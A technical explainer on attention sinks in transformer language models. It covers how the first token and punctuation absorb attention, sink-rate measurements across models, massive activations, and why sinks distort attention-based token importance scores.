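# Attention sinks and the measurement of token importance in language models

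## What do attention weights and token importance scores measure?

An attention sink is a token in a language model's input that receives far more attention than its content explains. The most common sink is the first token of the text, whatever that token is, but punctuation marks and other separators can be sinks too. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of the effect. Much of that work aims to make models more efficient or more stable, but sinks also make it harder to find out which words of a prompt a model relied on. Many of the scores used for this purpose are computed from attention weights, so a comma can score higher than every word relevant to the answer.

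### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model operates on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Some models place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS token) before every text. The first token is the one at position 1, whether or not it is a BOS token. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

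*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model adds an update to the vector at each position. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only way a token can affect a prediction made at another position, which is a large part of why it appeals to people who want to explain a model's predictions.

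Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examined a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads. A text of 1,000 tokens produces about half a million attention weights per head, or some 72 million across all the heads of that small GPT-2, which is too many to read one by one.

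In these models, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. This restriction, called causal masking, prevents the model from using the token it has to predict. It also means that earlier tokens can receive attention from more positions, from every position for the first token down to only the last position for the last token.

### The attention formula

From the vector $x_j$ at position $j$, a head computes a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value vector, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

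$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions of the head's keys. This is the softmax function. If one adds up the weights of position $i$ over all $j \le i$, the numerators add up to the denominator, so the sum is always 1. Exponentials are positive, so no weight is exactly zero. Position 500 thus has one unit of attention to divide among 500 tokens, 0.002 each on average, and the whole unit goes somewhere even if none of the 500 tokens helps with the next word. Su and colleagues report a widely discussed explanation of sinks that starts from this constraint.

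The head then uses the weights to add up value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $W_V$ produces the value vector and $W_O$ projects it back into the residual stream. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) calls $\tilde v_j$ the projected value vector. The model sums the outputs of all heads in a layer and adds the total to the residual stream at position $i$.

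An attention map, the usual way to visualize attention, shows $a_{ij}$ but not $\tilde v_j$, so it can be badly misleading about how much each token contributes to the output. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose projected value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.5. Direction also matters, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

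Above the first layer, $x_j$ no longer represents token $j$ alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that attention weights apply to representations that may already have mixed in information from other inputs. A high weight on position 40 may therefore reflect information that came from position 12. Position 1 is an exception because it can attend only to itself, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text in any layer. If a model always begins with the same BOS token, the vector at position 1 in a given layer is the same for every text.

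### Three meanings of importance

Calling a token important can mean that other positions attend to it a lot. Received attention measures this. For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compute the received attention of token $j$ as the average of $a_{ij}$ over all positions $i$ from $j$ to $T$. Other versions take a sum, or average again over heads and layers.

Importance may also mean contribution, which is how much of a head's output comes from the token. The simplest measure is value-weighted attention, $a_{ij}\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$, which is the attention weight times the length of the projected value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weight also accounts for direction and can be negative.

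A token's importance may also mean its effect, which is how much altering the token changes the model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explicitly uses this meaning. It defines influential tokens as those whose removal would substantially affect what the model generates, and measures the effect as the drop in the log-probability of the generated text. An intervention that removes, masks, zeroes or replaces part of the input or the computation is called an ablation.

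We can only measure a token's effect on a particular output. For example, a token's effect on the probability of "Paris" can differ from its effect on the probability of "Paris" relative to "London". The attention a token receives doesn't depend on this choice, since the weights behind a prediction are the same for every candidate word.

The three quantities can differ in several ways. In the numerical example above, a token receives high attention but makes a small contribution. A token can also contribute a lot to one head and still have no effect, because later layers don't use that head's output or because another token carries the same information. Ferrando and colleagues also describe "self-repair", in which later components compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled, so an ablation understates what the component normally does. A token can have a large effect with almost no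 attention from the final position if its content reached that position through tokens in between. The measured effect also depends on whether the experimenter deletes a word, zeroes its vector or swaps it for another word.

### The families of score

A token importance score is meant to measure how much an input token matters to a model's output. Most belong to one of four families.

| Family | Typical score for token *j* | What it measures directly | Computation for *n* tokens |
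|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | attention weights, averaged over positions, heads and layers | received attention | one forward pass |
| Value-aware | attention weight times length of the projected value vector, with or without direction | contribution to a head or layer | one forward pass |
| Perturbation-based | output with the token minus output without it | effect of one chosen alteration | *n* + 1 forward passes |
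| Gradient-based | gradient of the output at the token's vector, multiplied by that vector | estimated effect, from the slope at the actual input | one forward and one backward pass |

Each family has refinements. Attention rollout combines the attention matrices of successive layers to trace mixing back to the input, though Ferrando and colleagues note that it has been criticized for simplistic assumptions. Some perturbation methods, such as LIME, alter many random subsets of the input and fit a simple model to the results. Among gradient methods, Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would react to a change in the token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector gives saliency, an estimate of how much the token contributed to this prediction. Gradients can be close to zero where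 a well-trained model is already certain, so integrated gradients averages them along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one.

A major reason people still use attention weights is that the model already computes them. Bastings and Filippova found this reason weak because a backward pass also takes little computation. Five years later, Cohen-Wang and colleagues considered the extra computation and memory needed for gradients significant. They probably disagree because of scale, since the earlier debate mostly concerned small text classifiers. Of the four methods, perturbation requires the most computation on a long prompt because the ablations must be repeated for every new text.

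### What users want, and what a confound is

Few people are interested in received attention for its own sake. Bastings and Filippova found that researchers who use attention as an explanation often want, whether or not they say so, to find the input tokens most relevant to a prediction. The implied user was a model developer, who needs an accurate account of what the model computed (faithfulness) more than one that looks sensible to a human reader (plausibility).

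A developer who uses these scores usually wants to measure the influence of a token's content, that is, whether the output would differ if the token were a different word. A confound here is something that raises the score even when the property it should measure is absent. Position is the obvious candidate. If a full stop scores high at position 1, and so does any other token placed there, the high score is due to the position and is not evidence about full stops.

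Whether attention to position 1 is a confound depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who studies how heads work may be interested in exactly that attention, and Bastings and Filippova call research into the role of attention perfectly justified. The same number becomes a problem when it appears in a heat map over a prompt as evidence of what the model "used".

Tests of importance scores also have confounds. A common test removes or blurs part of the input according to the scores and measures how much the model's output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method may do well only because its perturbed inputs retain more information. The comparison is fair only if every method's perturbed inputs retain the same amount of information.

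### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers questioned attention weights before the work on sinks. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither condition held consistently in the paper's main models, which were BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that process a text in both directions) with a single attention step on top. The mean rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. Attention agreed no better with leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one word at a time. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients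 rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, which suggests that mixing information between words before the attention step was partly responsible for the low correlations.

To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights that did not change the prediction. In one negative film review, the trained model put heavy weight on "waste". They constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01.

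Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that the rest of the model is trained together with its attention weights, so substituting different weights for one text at a time does not show that a model could be trained to attend that way. They also argued that attention might be *an* explanation without being the only one. Finally, they showed that some of the datasets were poor test cases. On one set of news articles, a model with uniform attention had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so learning the weights made almost no difference to performance.

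One experiment tested the learned attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word without context. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the simpler network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with adversarial ones. On a similar task about anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the learned ones. Attention weights evidently carry some information about which words matter, but how much varies from task to task.

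Bastings and Filippova concluded that developers who want to know how relevant each input word is should use a method built to measure that. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, reached a similar view by mathematically deriving the attention, gradient and LIME explanations of a one-layer attention model. They also point out that attention weights are never negative, so no average of them can show that the word "questionable" in a review counted against a positive verdict.

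The question is still open for current models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* notes that the earlier studies mostly used encoder classifiers. It tests autoregressive models by shifting 16–24% of the attention mass and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Part of the difficulty has always been that a weak correlation does not show what else affects the weights.

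Sinks are one such driver, and researchers can measure them. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a large amount of attention but makes a limited semantic or task-specific contribution. The attention is simple to check. One of their criteria counts a token as a sink if the attention it receives, summed over positions, exceeds the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position gives out exactly 1 in total, so the average token also receives 1, and a factor of 1,000 can't flag any token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Checking the contribution requires a separate measure of the token's contribution or effect, so an attention map alone is not enough to identify a sink.

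Sinks are a better test case than the film reviews because an experimenter can manipulate their cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in that model to three interacting components, and disrupting any of them weakens, removes or relocates the sink. An experimenter can also put a different token at position 1, without changing the model, and see whether the score follows the original token or stays with the position.

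## Which tokens become sinks, and how much attention do they take?

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the effect before it had a name, in *What Does BERT Look At?* They studied BERT, an encoder in which every position can attend to both earlier and later tokens. BERT's input starts with a special token, [CLS], and another, [SEP], follows each passage. They ran the base model on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each made of two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. For each of the model's 144 heads, they averaged the attention that went to each type of token.

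In BERT, heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] took over half of all attention. It occurs twice in a 128-token segment, so that is more than 30 times the 1.6% it would get if attention were spread evenly. A second version of BERT behaved similarly, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues suggested that the reason may be frequency, since every input contains [CLS] and [SEP], which are never masked in training, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

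Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, used when a head's function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in that head. They also found evidence against another explanation, that [SEP] stores a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, the [SEP] positions should attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to [SEP] tokens.

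Clark et al. (2019) used gradients to test whether attention to [SEP] is a no-op, computing how steeply BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] were very small, so a little more or less attention to it hardly affects the output. This supports the no-op reading, but only for small changes. Removing [SEP] altogether would force the softmax to redistribute more than half of the attention in those layers among the other tokens, and a gradient measured at the original weights is weak evidence about the effect of such a large change.

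### The first token of a long text

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" and studied the question in models that generate text from left to right. They averaged attention in Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens. Positions attended mostly to recent tokens in the bottom two layers and heavily to the first token in all the layers above. The pattern was similar in texts of 128 tokens and in the larger Llama-2-70B.

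A token can easily stand out in a 16-token text, so measurements on longer texts are more informative. Xiao and colleagues took 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and recorded how much attention the last token gave to the first in every layer, averaged over heads. Outside the two bottom layers, the first token often received more than half of the attention, which is about 2,000 times the 1/4,096 it would get from an even spread. The content of the first few tokens seems to matter little. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks in Llama-2-13B, the model still attended strongly to them.

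These figures describe only the last position. They don't tell us how much attention the first token receives from the text as a whole.

Researchers also disagree about how many initial tokens act as sinks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models usually use several, mainly because adding only one or two of them back to a shortened cache did not fully restore performance in some models. Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, measured attention directly in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models and found that the first token dominates, with a gap of more than six standard deviations between it and the next few tokens (Cohen's *d* > 6.0). The two results are compatible, since a model may need a token that receives only a modest share of its attention. Su and colleagues cite a similar finding for LLaMA and other widely used models: in 98% of heads, the first token frequently gets the most attention. This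 figure describes only rank, since a token can come first with a weight of 0.1 if all the others have less.

### The sink rate

To compare models, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, reduced the attention maps to one number. They started from the received attention of token $k$ within a head, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{(l,h)}.$$

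Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ the head and $T$ the number of tokens in the text. The sink rate is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{L H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\alpha_k^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. They admit that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and the result doesn't depend too much on text length.

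On ordinary text, the sink rate for the first token was 92.47% in LLaMA2-7B and 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B. The sink rate counts the heads whose average attention to the token exceeds a threshold, here 0.3, so it doesn't show how much attention the token gets overall. Suppose nine of a model's ten heads give the first token 0.35 of their attention on average, and the tenth gives it 0.05. The sink rate is 90%, but the average attention to the first token is (9 × 0.35 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.32. If five heads in another model give it 0.95 and the other five give it 0.25, the sink rate is only 50%, but the first token gets 0.60 of the attention. At this threshold, a sink rate of 90% is compatible with any average share from about 0.27 to 0.93.

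Sink rate and share of attention differ widely in real models too. For Mistral-7B, Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 97.49%. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured the share of attention in the same model, pooled over all 1,024 heads and 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, and found that 60% went to sinks. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because these texts were much longer than the 64 tokens Gu and colleagues used. About half of the remaining attention went to the current token and its near neighbours, leaving roughly a fifth of the total for the rest of the window, where most of the words a user might want to rank would be.

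The choice of threshold matters less if heads fall into two distinct groups. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found this in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. Most heads gave the first position either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it, and very few fell in between. In the version with 1.7 billion parameters, 139 of 384 heads (36%) gave it more than half, and the paper reports that a cut-off of 40% or 60% would classify the heads almost identically. Heads must be less clearly separated in the models that Gu and colleagues tested, because the results for different thresholds diverge as texts get longer.

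### Length and content of the text

Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as the text gets longer, especially with a strict threshold. Softmax explains why one would expect this. Suppose the first token's score (the number inside the exponential) is higher than every other token's by a margin $m$, and all the others are equal. Position $i$ then gives the first token a weight of

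$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + i - 1}.$$

The margin $m$ must be about 4.1 for the weight to be one half at position 64. With the same margin, the weight at position 4,096 would be only 1.5%, because attention is shared among many more tokens. The margin would have to double to about 8.3 to keep the weight at one half. Real scores vary from token to token, but the calculation shows how strong the sink in Llama-2-7B must be for the first token to hold half of the attention at position 4,096. Sink rates are therefore comparable only if they come from texts of the same length.

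Subject matter makes little difference to the sink rate. Gu and colleagues took 100 samples from each of the 17 domains of the Pile, a large training corpus that includes patents, e-mails, legal texts and program code. The rates were similar across domains with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and fluctuated slightly with 0.4. Khalil reports a significant effect of text type, with the most first-token attention in short texts and the least in code. The results may disagree because Gu and colleagues count the heads above a threshold, while Khalil measures the amount of attention. If code lowered a head's first-token attention from 0.8 to 0.6, the amount would drop by a quarter, but the head would still count as a sink head at all three thresholds. The result for short texts probably reflects their length more than their content.

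Gu and colleagues ran a harder test with meaningless text, using sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and sequences of one random token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

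*First-token sink rates measured by Gu and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.3.*

Sinks still form in random text, so they don't depend on grammar or meaning. But Mistral-7B drops 22 points on random text, far more than the two LLaMA models do.

When the input is a single token repeated, the rate drops to zero in three of the four models, and Gu and colleagues proved why. Mistral and LLaMA encode position by rotating queries and keys, and add nothing to the token's own vector, so repeated tokens all start with the same vector. A weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights are. Every position therefore stays identical through all the layers, and nothing distinguishes the first one in a way that could attract attention. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its repeated tokens are never identical and its sink remains.

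*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also measured a first-token rate of 0.000 on repeated tokens in five models, then inserted a single different word, such as one "cat" among repetitions of "home". The rate rose to between 0.68 and 0.80 in Llama-2-7B and to between 0.42 and 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, but stayed near zero in Pythia-1B. Any text worth analysing contains more than one distinct word, so in practice these models always have a sink.

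### Differences between models

Of the four models in the table, GPT2-XL had the lowest sink rate on natural text. Khalil found the strongest reliance on the first token in Mistral, whereas Gu and colleagues measured a slightly higher sink rate in LLaMA3-8B than in Mistral. Both rates are above 97%, so nearly every head in both models passes the threshold, and the sink rate cannot show which model has the stronger sink.

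Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Among the five model families they compared, only Pythia had clearly more sink heads in its larger versions. A stronger sink also does not reliably indicate a better model. OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of comparable size, but the two perform about equally well on a test of common-sense sentence completion.

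Training a model to follow instructions changes the sink rate little. The rate went from 92.47% to 92.88% in LLaMA2-7B and from 99.02% to 98.85% in LLaMA3-8B. The largest change was in Mistral-7B, where it fell from 97.49% to 88.34%. Gu and colleagues call the effect insignificant, which seems fair for the LLaMA models but seems to slightly understate the change in Mistral.

Sinks also occur in models with few attention layers. Only four of Jamba's 32 layers have attention, and most of the others are Mamba layers, which pass information forward in a running state. The sink rate was 88.48% in one version of Jamba and 87.88% in another.

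The first few layers of a model usually have the weakest sinks, as Xiao and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B and Gu and colleagues found in several model families. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that attention to sinks in Mistral-7B is greatest in the early layers, which is hard to reconcile with the other findings unless "early" includes the layers just above the first few. Either way, an average over all layers combines layers with quite different amounts of sink attention.

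### Sinks away from the first position

Full stops and line breaks can be sinks in left-to-right models too, though Gu and colleagues note that these sinks vary between models and usually have no fixed position. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, for instance, the 1st and 11th tokens of one text both became sinks at the same layer and remained sinks for the rest of the network. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call such sinks primary and describe another kind that starts at a later layer.

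Wong and colleagues had models write out long solutions to mathematics problems and looked for tokens that attracted unusual attention. In DeepSeek-14B, the first three tokens were primary sinks. The tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 became sinks only at layer 22, and the researchers call these secondary sinks. Secondary sinks can appear anywhere in the text, mostly on tokens with little meaning. They draw less attention than the first token, but still a significant amount. Some last for only 2 layers and others for as many as 22, about half of the network.

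Wong and colleagues group secondary sinks that share a starting layer and a lifetime into a "level". QwQ-32B has three levels and Qwen3-14B has six. In most models, the number of levels falls as the model gets larger, so the sinks start and end at a few characteristic depths.

Attention to the first token falls to its lowest point in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear, and then recovers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the decline. The overlap in layers is consistent with this, but it is only a correlation, and they leave the root cause open.

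Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families and found secondary sinks in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, the mathematical versions of both, Qwen3, QwQ and the DeepSeek model described above. They found none in Llama-3.1, Phi-4, Mathstral or CodeLlama. Small base models have few or no secondary sinks, and the sinks become more prominent after extensive training on mathematics, as a comparison of Qwen2 with Qwen2-Math shows. To search efficiently, Wong and colleagues looked for tokens whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's (a cosine similarity above 0.95), so they may have missed sinks that work differently.

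Secondary sinks can distort importance scores even when the first token is ignored. In a 10,000-token solution from one of these models, a comma at position 2,768 could rank high in the later layers for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

In diffusion language models, sinks can move while the model is generating text. These models start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, and every position can attend to every other. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) examines three of them. In LLaDA-8B, sinks form on punctuation, white space and end-of-sequence tokens. They often stay in place for several steps and then vanish, though one appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. In Dream-7B, which was built from a left-to-right model, sinks often start at the rightmost masked token and shift left as the text fills in,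 regardless of what the tokens are. MMaDA-8B has fewer sinks, and most of them stay in place. Because sinks can move, an attention map of such a model is valid only for the step at which it was recorded. The paper's exact criterion for a sink is unclear. It requires a token's average received attention to exceed that of the others by 3, but an average of attention weights can't be greater than 1, so the paper presumably uses a different scale, such as percentages.

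Translation models have different sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the multilingual model NLLB-200, the sinks are language tags and punctuation marks, regardless of their position.

### Open-weight models of 2026

To measure a sink rate, the experimenter must know which token to check, which is less obvious in newer models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) located the main text sink in ten models that process both images and text. The sink was the first token in the models built on Qwen3 or Mistral. In the one built on Qwen2.5, it was a line break in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message). In three sizes of Gemma-4, it was the marker that opens a turn of the conversation, just after the BOS token. A sink rate computed only for the first token could therefore be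 low for Gemma-4 or the Qwen2.5-based model even though both have a strong sink.

Many recent models also restrict some of their layers to a sliding window, in which a position can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Once the first token has left the window, its weight in that layer must be zero, so the zero isn't evidence that the sink has disappeared. If half of a model's layers had short windows, its sink rate on a long text could hardly exceed 50%, even if every head that can attend to the first token gave it most of its attention. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Gemma-4 has only seven or eight layers with full attention, and it attends to its text sink only in those. Gu and colleagues found that in models with sliding windows the sink stays on the first token of the whole text, and that the oldest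 token still in the window typically doesn't become one.

Models also differ in the depth at which their sinks develop. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found that Llama's sink is already at full strength in the first layer measured, while Gemma's forms early and strengthens in later layers. Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states across its layers, so its sink has no single starting depth.

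GPT-OSS has a learnable sink, an extra term in the softmax that can absorb surplus attention without being a token in the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a similar term after finding that many of its model's heads used the first token as a sink. The learnable sink took most of this attention in some heads, but the first token remained the dominant sink in others. The final model omits the learnable sink, partly because of the added complexity.

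A model that gives less attention to its first token may still spread the rest unevenly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two softmax models, one of which had a gate that can scale down attention outputs. The gated model gave less attention to its first token, but at 768 tokens it favoured the end of the text more strongly than the other model did. The paper also notes that developers of the models with the longest advertised context windows do not publish figures for first-token attention. Most of the precise figures above come from texts of 64 to 4,096 tokens, and extrapolating them to a million tokens would be unwise because text length strongly affects attention weights.

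## How does a model direct attention to a token with little content?

A head gives a token a high attention weight only if the token's key fits the current query better than the other keys do. A sink's key must do this for almost every query, in most of the model's heads, and with almost any word at the first position. Researchers have traced most of the steps that produce such a key in Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models. Most of their explanations start from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself.

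### What sets the first position apart

At later positions, a head's output is a weighted average of several value vectors. At the first position, it is always the token's own value vector, unmixed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use a simple model to estimate the effect of averaging. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity $c$ with one shared direction, but otherwise points in a random direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If a head gives the tokens weights $a_j$, the expected squared length of its output is

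$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j a_j^2 .$$

The first position has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. If a later position spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, its squared weights sum to 1/64. The parts in which the value vectors differ mostly cancel and the shared part remains, so if the shared part has length $c = 0.5$, the output's length falls to about 0.51.

Peng and colleagues found the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B. Without a BOS token, the output of the first attention block had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. Length alone would be a poor way to identify the first token, since the second is only 6% shorter. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that increasing the variance of a token's attention output creates a sink, but scaling up the token's whole vector does not. A likely reason is that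 each block of these models first rescales its input to a standard length. This cancels any change in the vector's overall size, but not the change in direction that comes from adding a stronger attention output.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tested the role of self-attention by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token must. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at position 16 rose from 0.0073 to 0.8397, and in Qwen2-7B it rose from zero to 0.5085. The effect was weakest in Mistral-7B, where the rate rose from 0.0373 to 0.1509. Forcing self-attention in the early layers alone reproduced most of the effect.

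Position encodings seem to matter much less in these models. When the same experimenters gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, the sink rate in Llama-2-7B fell only from 0.9305 to 0.9273. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six ways of handling position, including no position encoding, and a first-token sink formed in every one.

### Massive activations

An early feed-forward block then adds very large values to a few dimensions of the first token's vector. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value they list is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer in this model, and at most four of them are massive activations. These massive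 activations always occur in the same two dimensions, appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a single block can produce such large numbers. The feed-forward block in Llama multiplies two projections of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected dimensions $k$, the output is approximately

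$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot \tilde x)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rescaled input vector, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number and $s$ is a direction that is nearly the same for all these dimensions. An input with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to $s$ produces an output 81 times as large as one with a similarity of 0.1. Because the dimensions share one trigger direction, they all jump together and keep nearly fixed ratios to each other.

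The first token attends only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token of the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training.

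Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single dimension of the feed-forward block's input triggers massive activations when its value is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model). This agrees with the other account if $s$ lies mostly along that dimension.

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but a trained model depends on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer of LLaMA2-7B where they first appear, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model evidently doesn't need them to vary with the input.

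### From a large value to a high attention weight

In these models, normalization rescales each vector before the attention block computes keys, queries and values, so a huge vector doesn't attract attention simply by producing a huge key. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length, multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and then applies a learned scaling. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so every vector has length 64 before the learned scaling.

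The two massive activations in this model average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the first token's vector a length of roughly 2,970. Rescaling reduces them to about 55 and −32 and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004, which removes almost everything that distinguished one word from another. Because the massive activations keep nearly the same ratio in every text, the rescaled vector and the key that each head computes from it are also nearly the same in every text.

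The remaining step is the match between this key and the queries. The attention score depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle between them:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key was much shorter than the average key, which on its own would make its score smaller. But its cosine similarity with the queries was so much higher that its score was still larger. For example, a key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 would give a score of 3 times the query's length, while a key of length 15 with a cosine of −0.1 would give −1.5 times the query's length.

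Sun, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B. After massive activations appear, many of the attention scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a slightly positive score is enough for a token to receive most of the attention. The first token's value vector is also short, which limits how much attending to it adds to the head's output.

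Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in some heads the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys than to the sink's key. These heads distribute attention according to content rather than concentrating it on the sink. To form a sink, a head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. In the 7-billion-parameter models they trained, the sink rate rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128.

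Massive activations are a common way to produce a sink, but a model may have a strong sink without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced normalization with a function that squashes each value separately and trained the model again. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. A model trained with attention blocks in place of all its feed-forward blocks had a sink rate of 73.9%.

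### The circuit in GPT-2

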